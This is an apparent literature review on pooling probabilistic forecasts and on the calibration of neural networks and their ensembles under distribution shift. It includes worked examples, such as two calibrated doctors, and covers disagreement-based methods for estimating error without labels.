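Some statisticians think this conflict matters less than it seems. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, objected that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it need not behave like one person's belief. This is a reasonable defence of a pool that summarizes opinion once, but it is less convincing if someone will keep updating the pooled probability and acting on it.

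The linear pool also fails to preserve independence, which *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists among the arguments against it. Suppose two engineers agree that two pumps fail independently, but one puts each pump's chance of failure at 10% and the other at 30%. Averaging their estimates gives each pump a 20% chance of failure, so the chance that both fail would be 4% if the failures were independent. But averaging their estimates for a double failure gives (1% + 9%)/2 = 5%. This may be a virtue, because if one engineer is right and we don't know which, a failure of the first pump is evidence for the higher rate and should raise our estimate for the second.

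### Two calibrated doctors

Suppose half of the patients referred to a clinic have an illness. Two doctors each run a different test and give the probability of illness as either 80% or 20%. Both doctors are calibrated. Their errors are independent, meaning that among sick patients, and separately among healthy ones, one doctor's result doesn't help predict the other's. Both doctors say 80% for 64 of every 100 sick patients and for only 4 of every 100 healthy ones. When both say 80%, the right probability is therefore 64/68, or 94%.

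| What the doctors say | Share of patients | Average | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, the other 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The average is underconfident whenever the doctors agree. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give an identity that shows by how much. They compare a forecast's actual Brier score with the score it would get on average if its probabilities were right:

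C(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

For a calibrated source, C is zero. It is positive for an overconfident source and negative for an underconfident one, although opposite errors can cancel, so a value of zero does not prove calibration. For a linear pool p̄,

C(p̄) = Σᵢ wᵢ C(pᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

The last term is never negative, so averaging lowers confidence unless the sources are identical. With two equally weighted sources, this term is half their mean squared gap. The doctors differ by 0.6 for 32% of patients, so the shortfall is ½ × 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.0576. The average's probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.189, but its actual score is 0.131.

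Averaging still gives better forecasts here than either doctor alone. Each doctor has a Brier score of 0.160, and the right probabilities would score 0.118. The average achieves about two-thirds of that possible improvement, but its 80% forecasts should not be read as an 80% chance.

For yes-or-no events, if the sources each make the best use of their own evidence and sometimes differ, a linear pool that gives every source some weight cannot always match the right probability given their reports. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit this result to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) and to their own earlier paper (2010). Hora (2004) proved a similar result for forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature.

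Gneiting and Ranjan's proof also covers such forecasts. Each day, we record the probability that a forecaster gave to temperatures at or below the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The linear pool's number is the average of the individual forecasters' numbers. Since these are not perfectly correlated, their average has a variance below 1/12. The outcome therefore falls near the middle of the pooled forecast too often, which means the pooled forecast is too wide.

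If the two doctors instead read the same test, they always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence and the combined probability should stay at 80%. A patient who hears "80%" from both doctors cannot tell whether the combined probability should be 80% or 94% without knowing how much evidence the doctors share. No formula that uses only the two numbers can therefore be right in both cases.

### Pushing the average away from the base rate

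Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from the base rate, to make up for evidence that the sources do not share. Neyman's version works in log-odds. Let ℓ₀ be the log-odds of the base rate and ℓᵢ those of source i. The pooled log-odds are

ℓ = ℓ₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ₀)

Each difference ℓᵢ − ℓ₀ measures the strength of one source's evidence. If there are m sources and every weight is 1/m, the formula averages the evidence and gives the ordinary logarithmic pool. If every weight is 1, it adds the evidence, which is exactly right when the sources' evidence is independent given the outcome. For the two doctors, adding the evidence combines odds of 4 to 1 from each into odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

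The combined probability depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose only 10% of patients are ill and two doctors with independent evidence each give a patient a 30% chance of being ill. Both estimates are above the base rate, so each doctor has found evidence for the illness, and combining that evidence raises the probability to 62%. Assuming a base rate of 50% would wrongly lower it to 16%.

Even when sources have separate evidence, adding it may produce a probability that is too extreme. Neyman describes a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two people each see a flip come up heads, and each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Adding their evidence would give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. This is too high even for different flips, because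 the two flips are independent given the coin's bias but not given only the result of the next flip.

In practice, forecasters compromise. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues (2014) did well on real forecasts with weights of 2/m, which double the logarithmic pool's distance from the base rate in log-odds. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* cites an estimate that the best multiplier lies between 1.161 and 3.921. With a base rate of 50%, the lowest multiplier in this range turns a pooled forecast of 80% into 83%, and the highest turns it into 99.6%. A multiplier that worked for one group of forecasters may therefore be badly wrong for a group that shares more of its evidence.

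Extremizing can also sacrifice the logarithmic pool's main advantage. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that if the pool's weights add up to one, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. If they add up to two, a test result that both doctors have already taken into account counts twice, unless we also update the base rate on it.

### Learning the correction from past cases

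One can fit a correction to cases with known outcomes instead of guessing how much evidence the sources share. The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting introduced in 2010, takes a weighted average and then passes it through an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. If both are 1, the average stays the same. If both are 3, an average of 80% becomes 94%, 50% stays the same, and 20% becomes 6%, which is almost exactly the correction needed in the example of the two doctors. Other values can make an overconfident average less extreme.

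Gneiting and Ranjan tested the method on simulated data. Three forecasters predicted a number that depended on one fact they all knew, three facts each known to only one of them, and noise. Each forecaster was calibrated. The researchers fitted the pools on 500 cases and tested them on another 500.

| Forecast | Typical predicted spread (standard deviation) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 1.73 | 1.99 |
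| Linear pool | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.57 | 1.89 |

The linear pool had a better log loss than any single forecaster, even though its forecasts were wider than theirs. The beta transformation removed most of the excess width and improved the log loss further. The test cases came from the same process as the fitting cases, so the sources' skill and the overlap in their evidence stayed the same. If two doctors who used to run separate tests start relying on the same laboratory, a curve that turns 80% into 94% will make their combined forecast overconfident.

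Past cases can also show which sources deserve more weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 derived the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. If two unbiased forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined error has a variance of 0.8. Equal weights give a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the better forecaster's variance of 1.

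Yet equal weights often do better in practice, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a simple equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. One explanation is that the best weights depend on error variances and correlations, which forecasters must estimate from limited data. A forecaster's relative accuracy can also change over time.

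Neyman and Roughgarden give a guarantee for adjusting the weights after every outcome. If the score is bounded and the pool is matched to it, a standard learning method does almost as well as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight, with an average gap per forecast that shrinks to zero. For the logarithmic pool and log loss, where a single confident mistake can produce an arbitrarily large loss, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* proves a guarantee that requires the sources to be calibrated. But fixed weights are a weak standard of comparison if a different source becomes the most reliable partway through.

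Roger Cooke's classical model weights human experts who have no long record of forecasts. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would depart from these percentages at least as much by chance. To set the expert's weight, the analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and can give no weight to experts whose calibration score is too low.

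Testing a performance-weighted combination on the same questions that set its weights gives it an unfair advantage. Colson and Cooke addressed this in a 2017 cross-validation of 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies when they set and tested the weights on the same questions, and in 26 when they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. On those new questions, the performance-weighted combinations were less well calibrated than the equal-weighted ones, but they won on a score that also rewards narrow ranges. This is good evidence that expert performance carries over to similar questions. It is weaker evidence for questions of a different kind, which are often the reason for consulting experts.

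Changing the weights cannot solve the problem of the two doctors, because any weighted average of 80% and 80% is 80%. Weights that sum to one can account for differences in skill, but they cannot add up separate pieces of evidence.

### What calibration alone can establish

Two papers from 2026 examine how much one can conclude without assuming independent evidence or fitting a correction to past outcomes. Guo and colleagues, who constructed the two calibrated rain forecasters, assume only that each source is calibrated. They choose the decision rule with the best worst-case payoff across all sets of true probabilities consistent with that assumption.

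In the example of the two doctors, the first doctor says 80% for 50 of every 100 patients, and 40 of those 50 are ill. The second doctor also says 80% for 34 of the 50, but says 20% for the other 16. Only 10 of all the patients to whom the second doctor gives 20% are ill, so at most 10 of these 16 are. At least 30 of the 34 patients to whom both doctors give 80% must therefore be ill, which is 88%.

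Two doctors who disagree about a third of their patients cannot be using identical evidence, though a single pair of reports would not be enough to show this. Together, the doctors can justify a treatment that is worth giving only when the chance of illness is above 85%, even though neither could justify it alone.

Guo and colleagues prove that when the sources are exactly calibrated, their rule guarantees at least as good a payoff as following the best single source. A decision-maker can learn the rule from past forecasts alone. But the forecasts must come from a fixed joint distribution, and they show that the guarantee can fail otherwise. The sources must also stay calibrated. Distribution shift can break both conditions, and a decision-maker who sees no outcomes could not tell that calibration had failed.

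Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, aim to build a new calibrated source from existing ones. In their example, three types of case are equally common. One expert cannot tell the first two types apart and gives both a probability of 0.3, and gives the third 0.7. Another gives the first type 0.1 but cannot tell the other two apart and gives both 0.6. Since the first two types average 0.3 and the first is 0.1, the second must be 0.5. A new source can therefore report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, which are the true probabilities. Simple averaging would give 0.2, 0.45 and 0.65.

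Besides the forecasts themselves, this requires knowing how common each type of case is and what each expert says about it, which a hospital might learn from years of records. The computation is efficient if the new source may randomize, so that two identical patients can receive different probabilities. Medicine would usually want every patient of the same type to receive the same probability, but under that requirement even deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

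### When averaging is the right answer

Averaging lowers confidence, so it improves calibration when the sources are overconfident. Suppose the two doctors still run separate tests and are each right 80% of the time, but now say 94% or 6%. Their average is 94% or 6% when they agree and 50% when they disagree. These are the correct probabilities, so the average is perfectly calibrated even though each doctor is overconfident. In the identity, each doctor's overconfidence of about 0.125 exactly offsets half their mean squared gap.

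This helps explain why deep ensembles are often better calibrated than their members. But Rahaman and Thiery show that averaging can also make calibration worse. They trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Monte Carlo dropout networks had an average ECE of 4.9%, and combining 20 of them raised it to 9.1%. They recommend recalibrating the averaged predictions.

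The sources' errors must also be at least partly independent. If both overconfident doctors read the same test, they always agree, and their average is as overconfident as they are. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information. The same concern applies to language models trained on much of the same text.

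Extremizing, the beta-transformed pool and Tang and Zhang's method all assume that there is one correct probability given the available evidence, as do performance weights when the aim is accuracy. Guo and colleagues assume that a correct probability exists but do not try to identify it. The linear pool does not need this assumption. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the linear pool can be justified "procedurally", as a fair way of reaching a collective view, but not "epistemically", as a way of finding the truth. For finding the truth, they favor geometric averaging when the sources share their information and multiplying probabilities when each has private information.

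If eight out of ten content moderators find a joke insulting, the average of their votes is 80%, which accurately describes how their opinions divide. Extremizing that average to 94% would make the description wrong.

Pooling can also produce a range instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) discusses rules that turn probabilities of 20% and 40% into the range from 20% to 40%. A range shows that sources disagree, but it does not show when they reinforce each other. If two doctors both say 80%, the range is just 80%, even if their separate tests make the right probability 94%.

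## Tests of calibration under distribution shift

Temperature scaling and the fitted pools of the previous section learn their corrections from past cases, so the corrections can be wrong when the cases change. Researchers measure how wrong they are by fitting a model on one distribution and testing it on labelled data that differ from that distribution by increasing amounts.

In a typical test, researchers train networks on ordinary photographs and fit any correction, such as a temperature, on held-out photographs of the same kind. They then alter the test photographs, for example by adding fog at five strengths, and keep the original labels. At each strength they compute accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score without refitting the networks or the correction.

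Accuracy usually falls as the distribution shift gets more severe, for example as fog in the test images thickens. If confidence falls by the same amount, the expected calibration error (ECE) can stay low, but the Brier score still gets worse.

Suppose a network makes yes-or-no diagnoses with 97% confidence and gets 90% of them right. A temperature of 1.58 lowers its confidence to 90%. On blurred scans, its raw confidence is 93% but its accuracy is 70%. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 84%, so the overconfidence shrinks from 23 percentage points to 14. Removing it entirely would require a temperature of about 3, which could be found only with labelled blurred scans.

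### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, producing 80 altered versions of each set. They also tested models that predict clicks on online advertisements, simulating shift by replacing a growing share of the entries in each record with random ones. The table gives the ECE of four methods across the altered image sets. Each ensemble had ten networks.

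| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on unaltered images and under mild corruption, but its ECE rose steeply as the corruption got stronger. Even with temperature scaling, the ECE was 18% or more on a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 versions. On the advertising data, temperature scaling worsened both the ECE and the Brier score. Ensembles had the best median Brier score on all three datasets. Adding networks, up to 50, kept improving the results, but most of the gain came from the first five.

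The methods ranked in much the same order on most tasks, except on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the researchers rotated or moved sideways. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian approximation that learns a range of values for each weight, was the best method on MNIST under strong shift, even though it was the least accurate on unaltered digits. It was hard to train on larger tasks, and its ECE on the advertising data was 25%. A method's success on a small, easy dataset was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

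Inputs from categories a network has never learned are even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

Ensembles might do well because ten networks have more weights than one. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in their single networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong corruption. Abe and colleagues, however, found that a network four times as wide matched an ensemble of four. The two results are compatible because doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the wider network is still far smaller than an ensemble of ten.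 A modest increase in size therefore doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage, but a larger one could still account for much of it.

### Natural shifts

An experimenter can control the strength of artificial fog or blur exactly, but the results may not carry over to shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration on eight tasks with natural shifts. For example, they trained networks on mammograms from one type of scanner and tested them on mammograms from others, and they trained networks on eye photographs from the United States and tested them on ones from France and India. Other tasks involved new staining methods for tissue slides, wildlife cameras in new places, and drawings instead of photographs. In all, they trained 420 networks with five training methods and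 tested ten ways of correcting the outputs afterwards.

Two of the training methods discourage high confidence directly. Label smoothing moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. With ten classes and the setting used here, the correct class counts as 95.5% instead of 100%. Entropy regularization rewards more spread-out forecasts. Without a correction after training, networks trained from scratch with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two tasks their ECE was half that of ordinary training. With a correction, the training method made no consistent difference.

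The most reliable correction for a single network was to add pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, and label each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. The researchers then fitted the temperature as usual. This crude method worked at least as well as a more elaborate one designed for shifted data, and it helped even when the task was reading X-rays.

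This may be because texture images can only push the temperature up during temperature scaling, since the log loss on such an image is lowest when the forecast gives every class the same probability. A higher temperature helps if shift would otherwise make the forecasts overconfident, but it can worsen calibration on familiar data. On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that corrections that lowered the ECE under shift tended to raise it on unshifted images.

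Better pretraining improved calibration in both settings. Fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied after training. Size did not explain the advantage, since calibration tended to get worse with size among networks trained from scratch, and a foundation model was better calibrated than a network of the same design trained from scratch.

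Averaging the forecasts of three randomly chosen networks also gave better calibration under shift than using each network alone, with every correction tried. The best results overall came from fine-tuning foundation models, temperature scaling each one, and averaging their forecasts.

### Corrections that make calibration worse

Correcting a calibration error on familiar data can expose a larger one under shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image networks with three newer ones trained on much larger image collections. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%.

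Corrupting the photographs reduced accuracy faster than confidence. This made the older networks more overconfident, but it brought the newer ones closer to calibration because they had been underconfident. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, so corruption made the scaled newer networks overconfident. For a network called EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 3.4 points at the fifth, compared with no correction. It also raised ConvNeXt's ECE on a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool an older network.

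Newer networks can still need correction. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned several of the networks on images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate for all of them, including the newer ones. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs, which few medical applications have.

Satellite images give a starker example of a correction that has no effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a new final layer on each of 16 image networks to classify scenes seen from above, keeping the other weights fixed. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. Average accuracy was 84% on clear images, 34% with cloud at the third strength, and 15% at the fifth.

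The researchers fitted each temperature on 400 clear images. At the third cloud strength, the average ECE of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after. For those pretrained on general photographs, it rose from 24.1% to 25.1%. The average ECE on clear images was already below 4%, so the fitting had little error to correct, and the clear images contained no information about the effect of cloud.

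Ensembles of five only partly improved calibration. For one network, ensembling lowered the ECE by 2.6 percentage points at the third cloud strength but raised it by 2.7 at the fifth. The members shared one fixed network and differed only in the final layer, which limited how much they could disagree, so this is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

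The satellite-pretrained networks' internal representations changed less when cloud or noise hid part of the scene. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this made them the more overconfident group, because the final layer received similar numbers and produced similar confidence. The evidence is only a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, had a stable representation but made the fewest confident errors of this type.

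Calibration tests on clear images were also almost useless for choosing among the 16 networks. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was only 0.07 between the networks' ECE on clear images and their ECE with cloud at the third strength, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. A hospital or mapping agency that picks the best-calibrated model on its existing data may therefore get one that is no better calibrated than the others when conditions change.

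### Whether to calibrate before or after averaging

Someone with an ensemble can calibrate each network and then average the forecasts, or average first and calibrate the result. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two on unshifted data. With the full CIFAR-100 training set, they got these results:

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
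| Average of the uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Calibrate each, then average | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Average, then calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

Calibrating the members before averaging them gave the ensemble a higher ECE than not calibrating. Most of the experiments used scarce data, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of which were kept for fitting the temperature. In those experiments, too, averaging before calibrating generally worked better.

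Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, add to the previous section's averaging identity a second argument that averaging lowers confidence, and theirs applies directly to the top-ranked label. Each network gives its own top label at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top label, so the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed its members' average confidence. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident.

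Rahaman and Thiery's calibrated networks were right 70.8% of the time, with a remaining ECE of 2.1%. The average confidence of their ensemble could therefore be at most about 73%, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so the ensemble was underconfident.

Scaling before averaging does not always increase calibration error so much. In Wu and Gales's tests on CIFAR-100, ensembles of three modern designs had an ECE of 1.6% to 2.1% with scaling before averaging and 1.6% to 1.8% with scaling afterwards.

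One can also apply a temperature before averaging but choose it to suit the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery chose a single temperature for all networks to minimize the loss of the averaged forecast. This left each network slightly overconfident, and averaging then brought the ensemble close to calibration. The results were about as good as those from averaging first. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, also favor a shared temperature after tests on images, graphs, tables and news articles. On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature often helped only a little, and on the graph task it could raise the ensemble's ECE. On familiar data, the temperature should suit the averaged forecast, whether one applies it before or after averaging.

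Roschewitz and colleagues found that temperature scaling each network before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted images than scaling the average. But on unshifted images, scaling the average gave the lower ECE on five of the eight tasks.

A plausible explanation is that two errors cancel. Calibrating the members first leaves the ensemble underconfident, and shift then pushes it towards overconfidence. Suppose an ensemble's accuracy falls under shift and its confidence falls only half as much:

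| Data | Accuracy | Confidence if averaged first | Confidence if calibrated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Mild shift | 76% | 78% | 70% |
| Severe shift | 60% | 70% | 62% |

Averaging before calibrating is better on familiar data and under mild shift, where its confidence is off by at most 2 percentage points. Under severe shift it is overconfident by 10 points, while calibrating before averaging is off by 2.

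Hekler and colleagues observed this cancellation in single networks. Similarly, training methods that discourage confidence often improve calibration under shift but worsen it on familiar data. For ensembles, the explanation remains an inference, because Roschewitz and colleagues report ECE and the Brier score, neither of which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

One of their results also fits the explanation less easily. Adding texture images to the calibration set often made the ensemble's ECE worse, whether they calibrated before or after averaging. If calibrating the average leaves an ensemble overconfident under shift, the extra images should have helped, as they do for single networks. They may have pushed the ensemble too far towards underconfidence, but one would need its average confidence and accuracy to tell.

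Averaging may also respond to the shift itself, because it lowers confidence most where the members disagree most, and members usually disagree more on shifted images. Calibrating an underconfident average uses a temperature below one, which raises confidence on every input and so undoes part of this response. If this is the main reason for the result, raising a single network's temperature cannot replace an ensemble, which lowers confidence more on the inputs where its members disagree. If averaging helps only by adding a fixed amount of underconfidence, a higher temperature could provide much of the benefit with much less computation. Comparing average confidence with accuracy at each strength of shift, for both orders of averaging and calibrating, would help to separate the two explanations.

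Averaging before calibrating can also work under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup, which tends to make them underconfident, and tested them on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for their uncalibrated average, and 1.7% for the calibrated average. They did not try calibrating the members first in this test. The uncalibrated average was more accurate than its members but had a higher ECE, so it was almost certainly still underconfident despite the noise, and raising its confidence was the right correction.

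Whether to average or calibrate first therefore depends on how much shift to expect. Averaging first suits data that resemble the calibration set. Calibrating first relies on the shift creating about as much overconfidence as averaging removes, and nobody can check this without labels from the new data.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments change the images and keep the labels. Lehmann and colleagues point out that their corruptions count as covariate shift only as long as one can still recover the label. A harbor under complete cloud cover keeps the label "harbor" even if no observer could identify it. In that case, the only possible improvement is a less confident forecast. If the harbor looks unfamiliar but an expert could still recognize it, a better network could also get the answer right. Accuracy and ECE do not distinguish these cases.

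Four of the eight tasks in Roschewitz and colleagues' study also change how common each label is, which can change the right forecast for an identical image. A scan that indicates an 80% chance of disease where half the patients are ill indicates only a 50% chance where a fifth are. But these tasks change prevalence along with the scanner, the location or the type of image, so their results cannot show how much of the calibration error each change caused.

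The tests also use a single correct label for each case, and none of them varies how much experts agree. Two radiologists may put the same mammogram in different density categories. A network that gives one category 60% and the next 40% may accurately reflect that disagreement, but the test compares its forecast only with the recorded category. The tests also don't include hospitals where radiologists draw the line between categories in a different place. The images there could look exactly like the training images while many of the labels changed, so a network that had stayed calibrated through every kind of blur and cloud could still mispredict how those radiologists would label them.

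## Using disagreement to detect errors without labels

When a hospital installs a new scanner, it gets new scans immediately but may wait months for the biopsies that show which diagnoses were right. Running the calibration tests in the previous section requires those results. In the meantime, the hospital can run two networks on the same unlabelled scans and measure their disagreement rate, which is the share of scans on which they choose different labels. This rate depends only on each network's top-ranked label, so two networks that put the chance of cancer at 60% and 99% count as agreeing.

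### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of cases could disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never make a mistake on the same case. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even for networks trained on the same data, and proved a theorem that helps explain why.

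Suppose we train a very large number of copies of a network and record what share of them choose each label for an input. In the theorem, these vote shares are the ensemble's forecast, whereas an ordinary deep ensemble averages probabilities. The theorem assumes class-aggregated calibration, which means that vote shares match how often labels are correct when we count all classes together. For example, of all the labels that get 20% of the votes on some input, 20% should be correct. Under this condition, the expected disagreement rate between two copies equals the expected error rate of one copy.

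If 80% of the copies classify each patient in a group as ill and 20% classify each as healthy, two randomly chosen copies disagree about any one of these patients with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of the patients are ill. A randomly chosen copy then misclassifies 20% of the ill patients, which is 16% of the group, and 80% of the healthy patients, which is another 16%. Its error rate is therefore also 32%. The majority vote is wrong for only 20% of the group, so the disagreement rate estimates the error of a single network, not of the ensemble.

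To prove this for any number of labels, let qₖ be the vote share of label k, and let y be the correct label. On one input, two copies disagree with probability Σₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ). One copy is wrong with probability 1 − q_y, which equals Σₖ 1[y = k](1 − qₖ), where 1[y = k] is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Calibration means that, over all labels with the same vote share qₖ, the average of 1[y = k] is qₖ. Replacing 1[y = k] with this average shows that the expected error equals the expected disagreement.

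The proof also holds for models other than neural networks and for test cases that don't resemble the training cases, as long as the votes are calibrated on the test cases. If the votes stay at 80% and 20% after a shift and only 60% of the patients are ill, the disagreement rate is still 32% while the error rate rises to 44%.

On CIFAR-100, the match depended on how the copies differed. The table gives averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 images. The last column is the class-aggregated calibration error, which Jiang and colleagues prove is an upper limit on the gap between the two rates.

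| What differed between copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% | 0.13 |
| Training images only | 68.2% | 69.8% | 0.14 |
| Starting weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% | 0.38 |
| Order of training images only | 67.9% | 58.8% | 0.39 |

The last two rows are the relevant ones for deep ensembles, whose members share their training images. In those rows, the disagreement rate was about 9 percentage points too low. On CIFAR-10 it was about 3 points too low. A likely reason is that copies trained on the same images share more of their mistakes, and a shared mistake produces no disagreement. Calibration error was also higher in these rows, as the theorem would suggest, but the upper limit it set on the gap was at least 38 points, while the actual gap was 9.

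Jiang and colleagues also tested networks under distribution shift, using a dataset that shows the same seven categories as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Networks trained on cartoons and tested on art had an error rate of 26% and a disagreement rate of 25%. Networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches also had a disagreement rate of 25%, but their error rate was 72%. Using disagreement to estimate error without labels would have given 25% in both cases.

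### Checking the condition takes labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a simpler proof and argue that the theorem is weaker than it seems. The expected disagreement rate on an input is 1 − Σₖ qₖ², the quadratic uncertainty of the vote shares qₖ. This is the error rate the ensemble would have if its own forecast were right. The theorem therefore reduces to the fact that a calibrated forecast correctly predicts its own error rate, which also holds for a single calibrated network. It also follows that this kind of disagreement measures total uncertainty, including the aleatoric part.

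Their main objection is that the argument is circular, because checking whether the votes are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and with those labels one could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the critique.

Calibration can be worse on shifted data than on familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using both the ordinary test images and a shifted set that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same categories. They started with the images on which the networks agreed most and gradually added those with more disagreement. On both sets, all three of their calibration measures got worse as disagreement increased, and calibration was worse overall on the shifted set. The calibration condition therefore fails most when networks disagree and data shift,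 which is when a warning is most needed.

But the gap between error and disagreement stopped growing as they added more contested images, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The estimate worked better than the calibration measures suggested. The relationship is a useful empirical pattern for some datasets, but we cannot use the theorem to predict which ones, and the sketches show how badly the estimate can fail.

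### Comparing agreement on old and new data

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy without assuming calibration. They build on a finding by Miller and colleagues that, on many benchmarks, networks' accuracies on new data lie close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on old data. That line could be used to predict any network's accuracy on the new data, but fitting it requires labels for that data. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of networks, which can be measured without labels, often lie on almost the same line.

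The lines are straightest after a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. For CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs, this line gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88 on foggy ones, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 81%. The line through the networks' actual accuracies gives 80%.

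Where the linear relation was strong, the method's predictions were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. The method works across different network designs, and users can partly check its reliability without labels by looking at how well a line fits the agreement data. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. Users could have seen from the poor fit for agreement that the prediction was unreliable.

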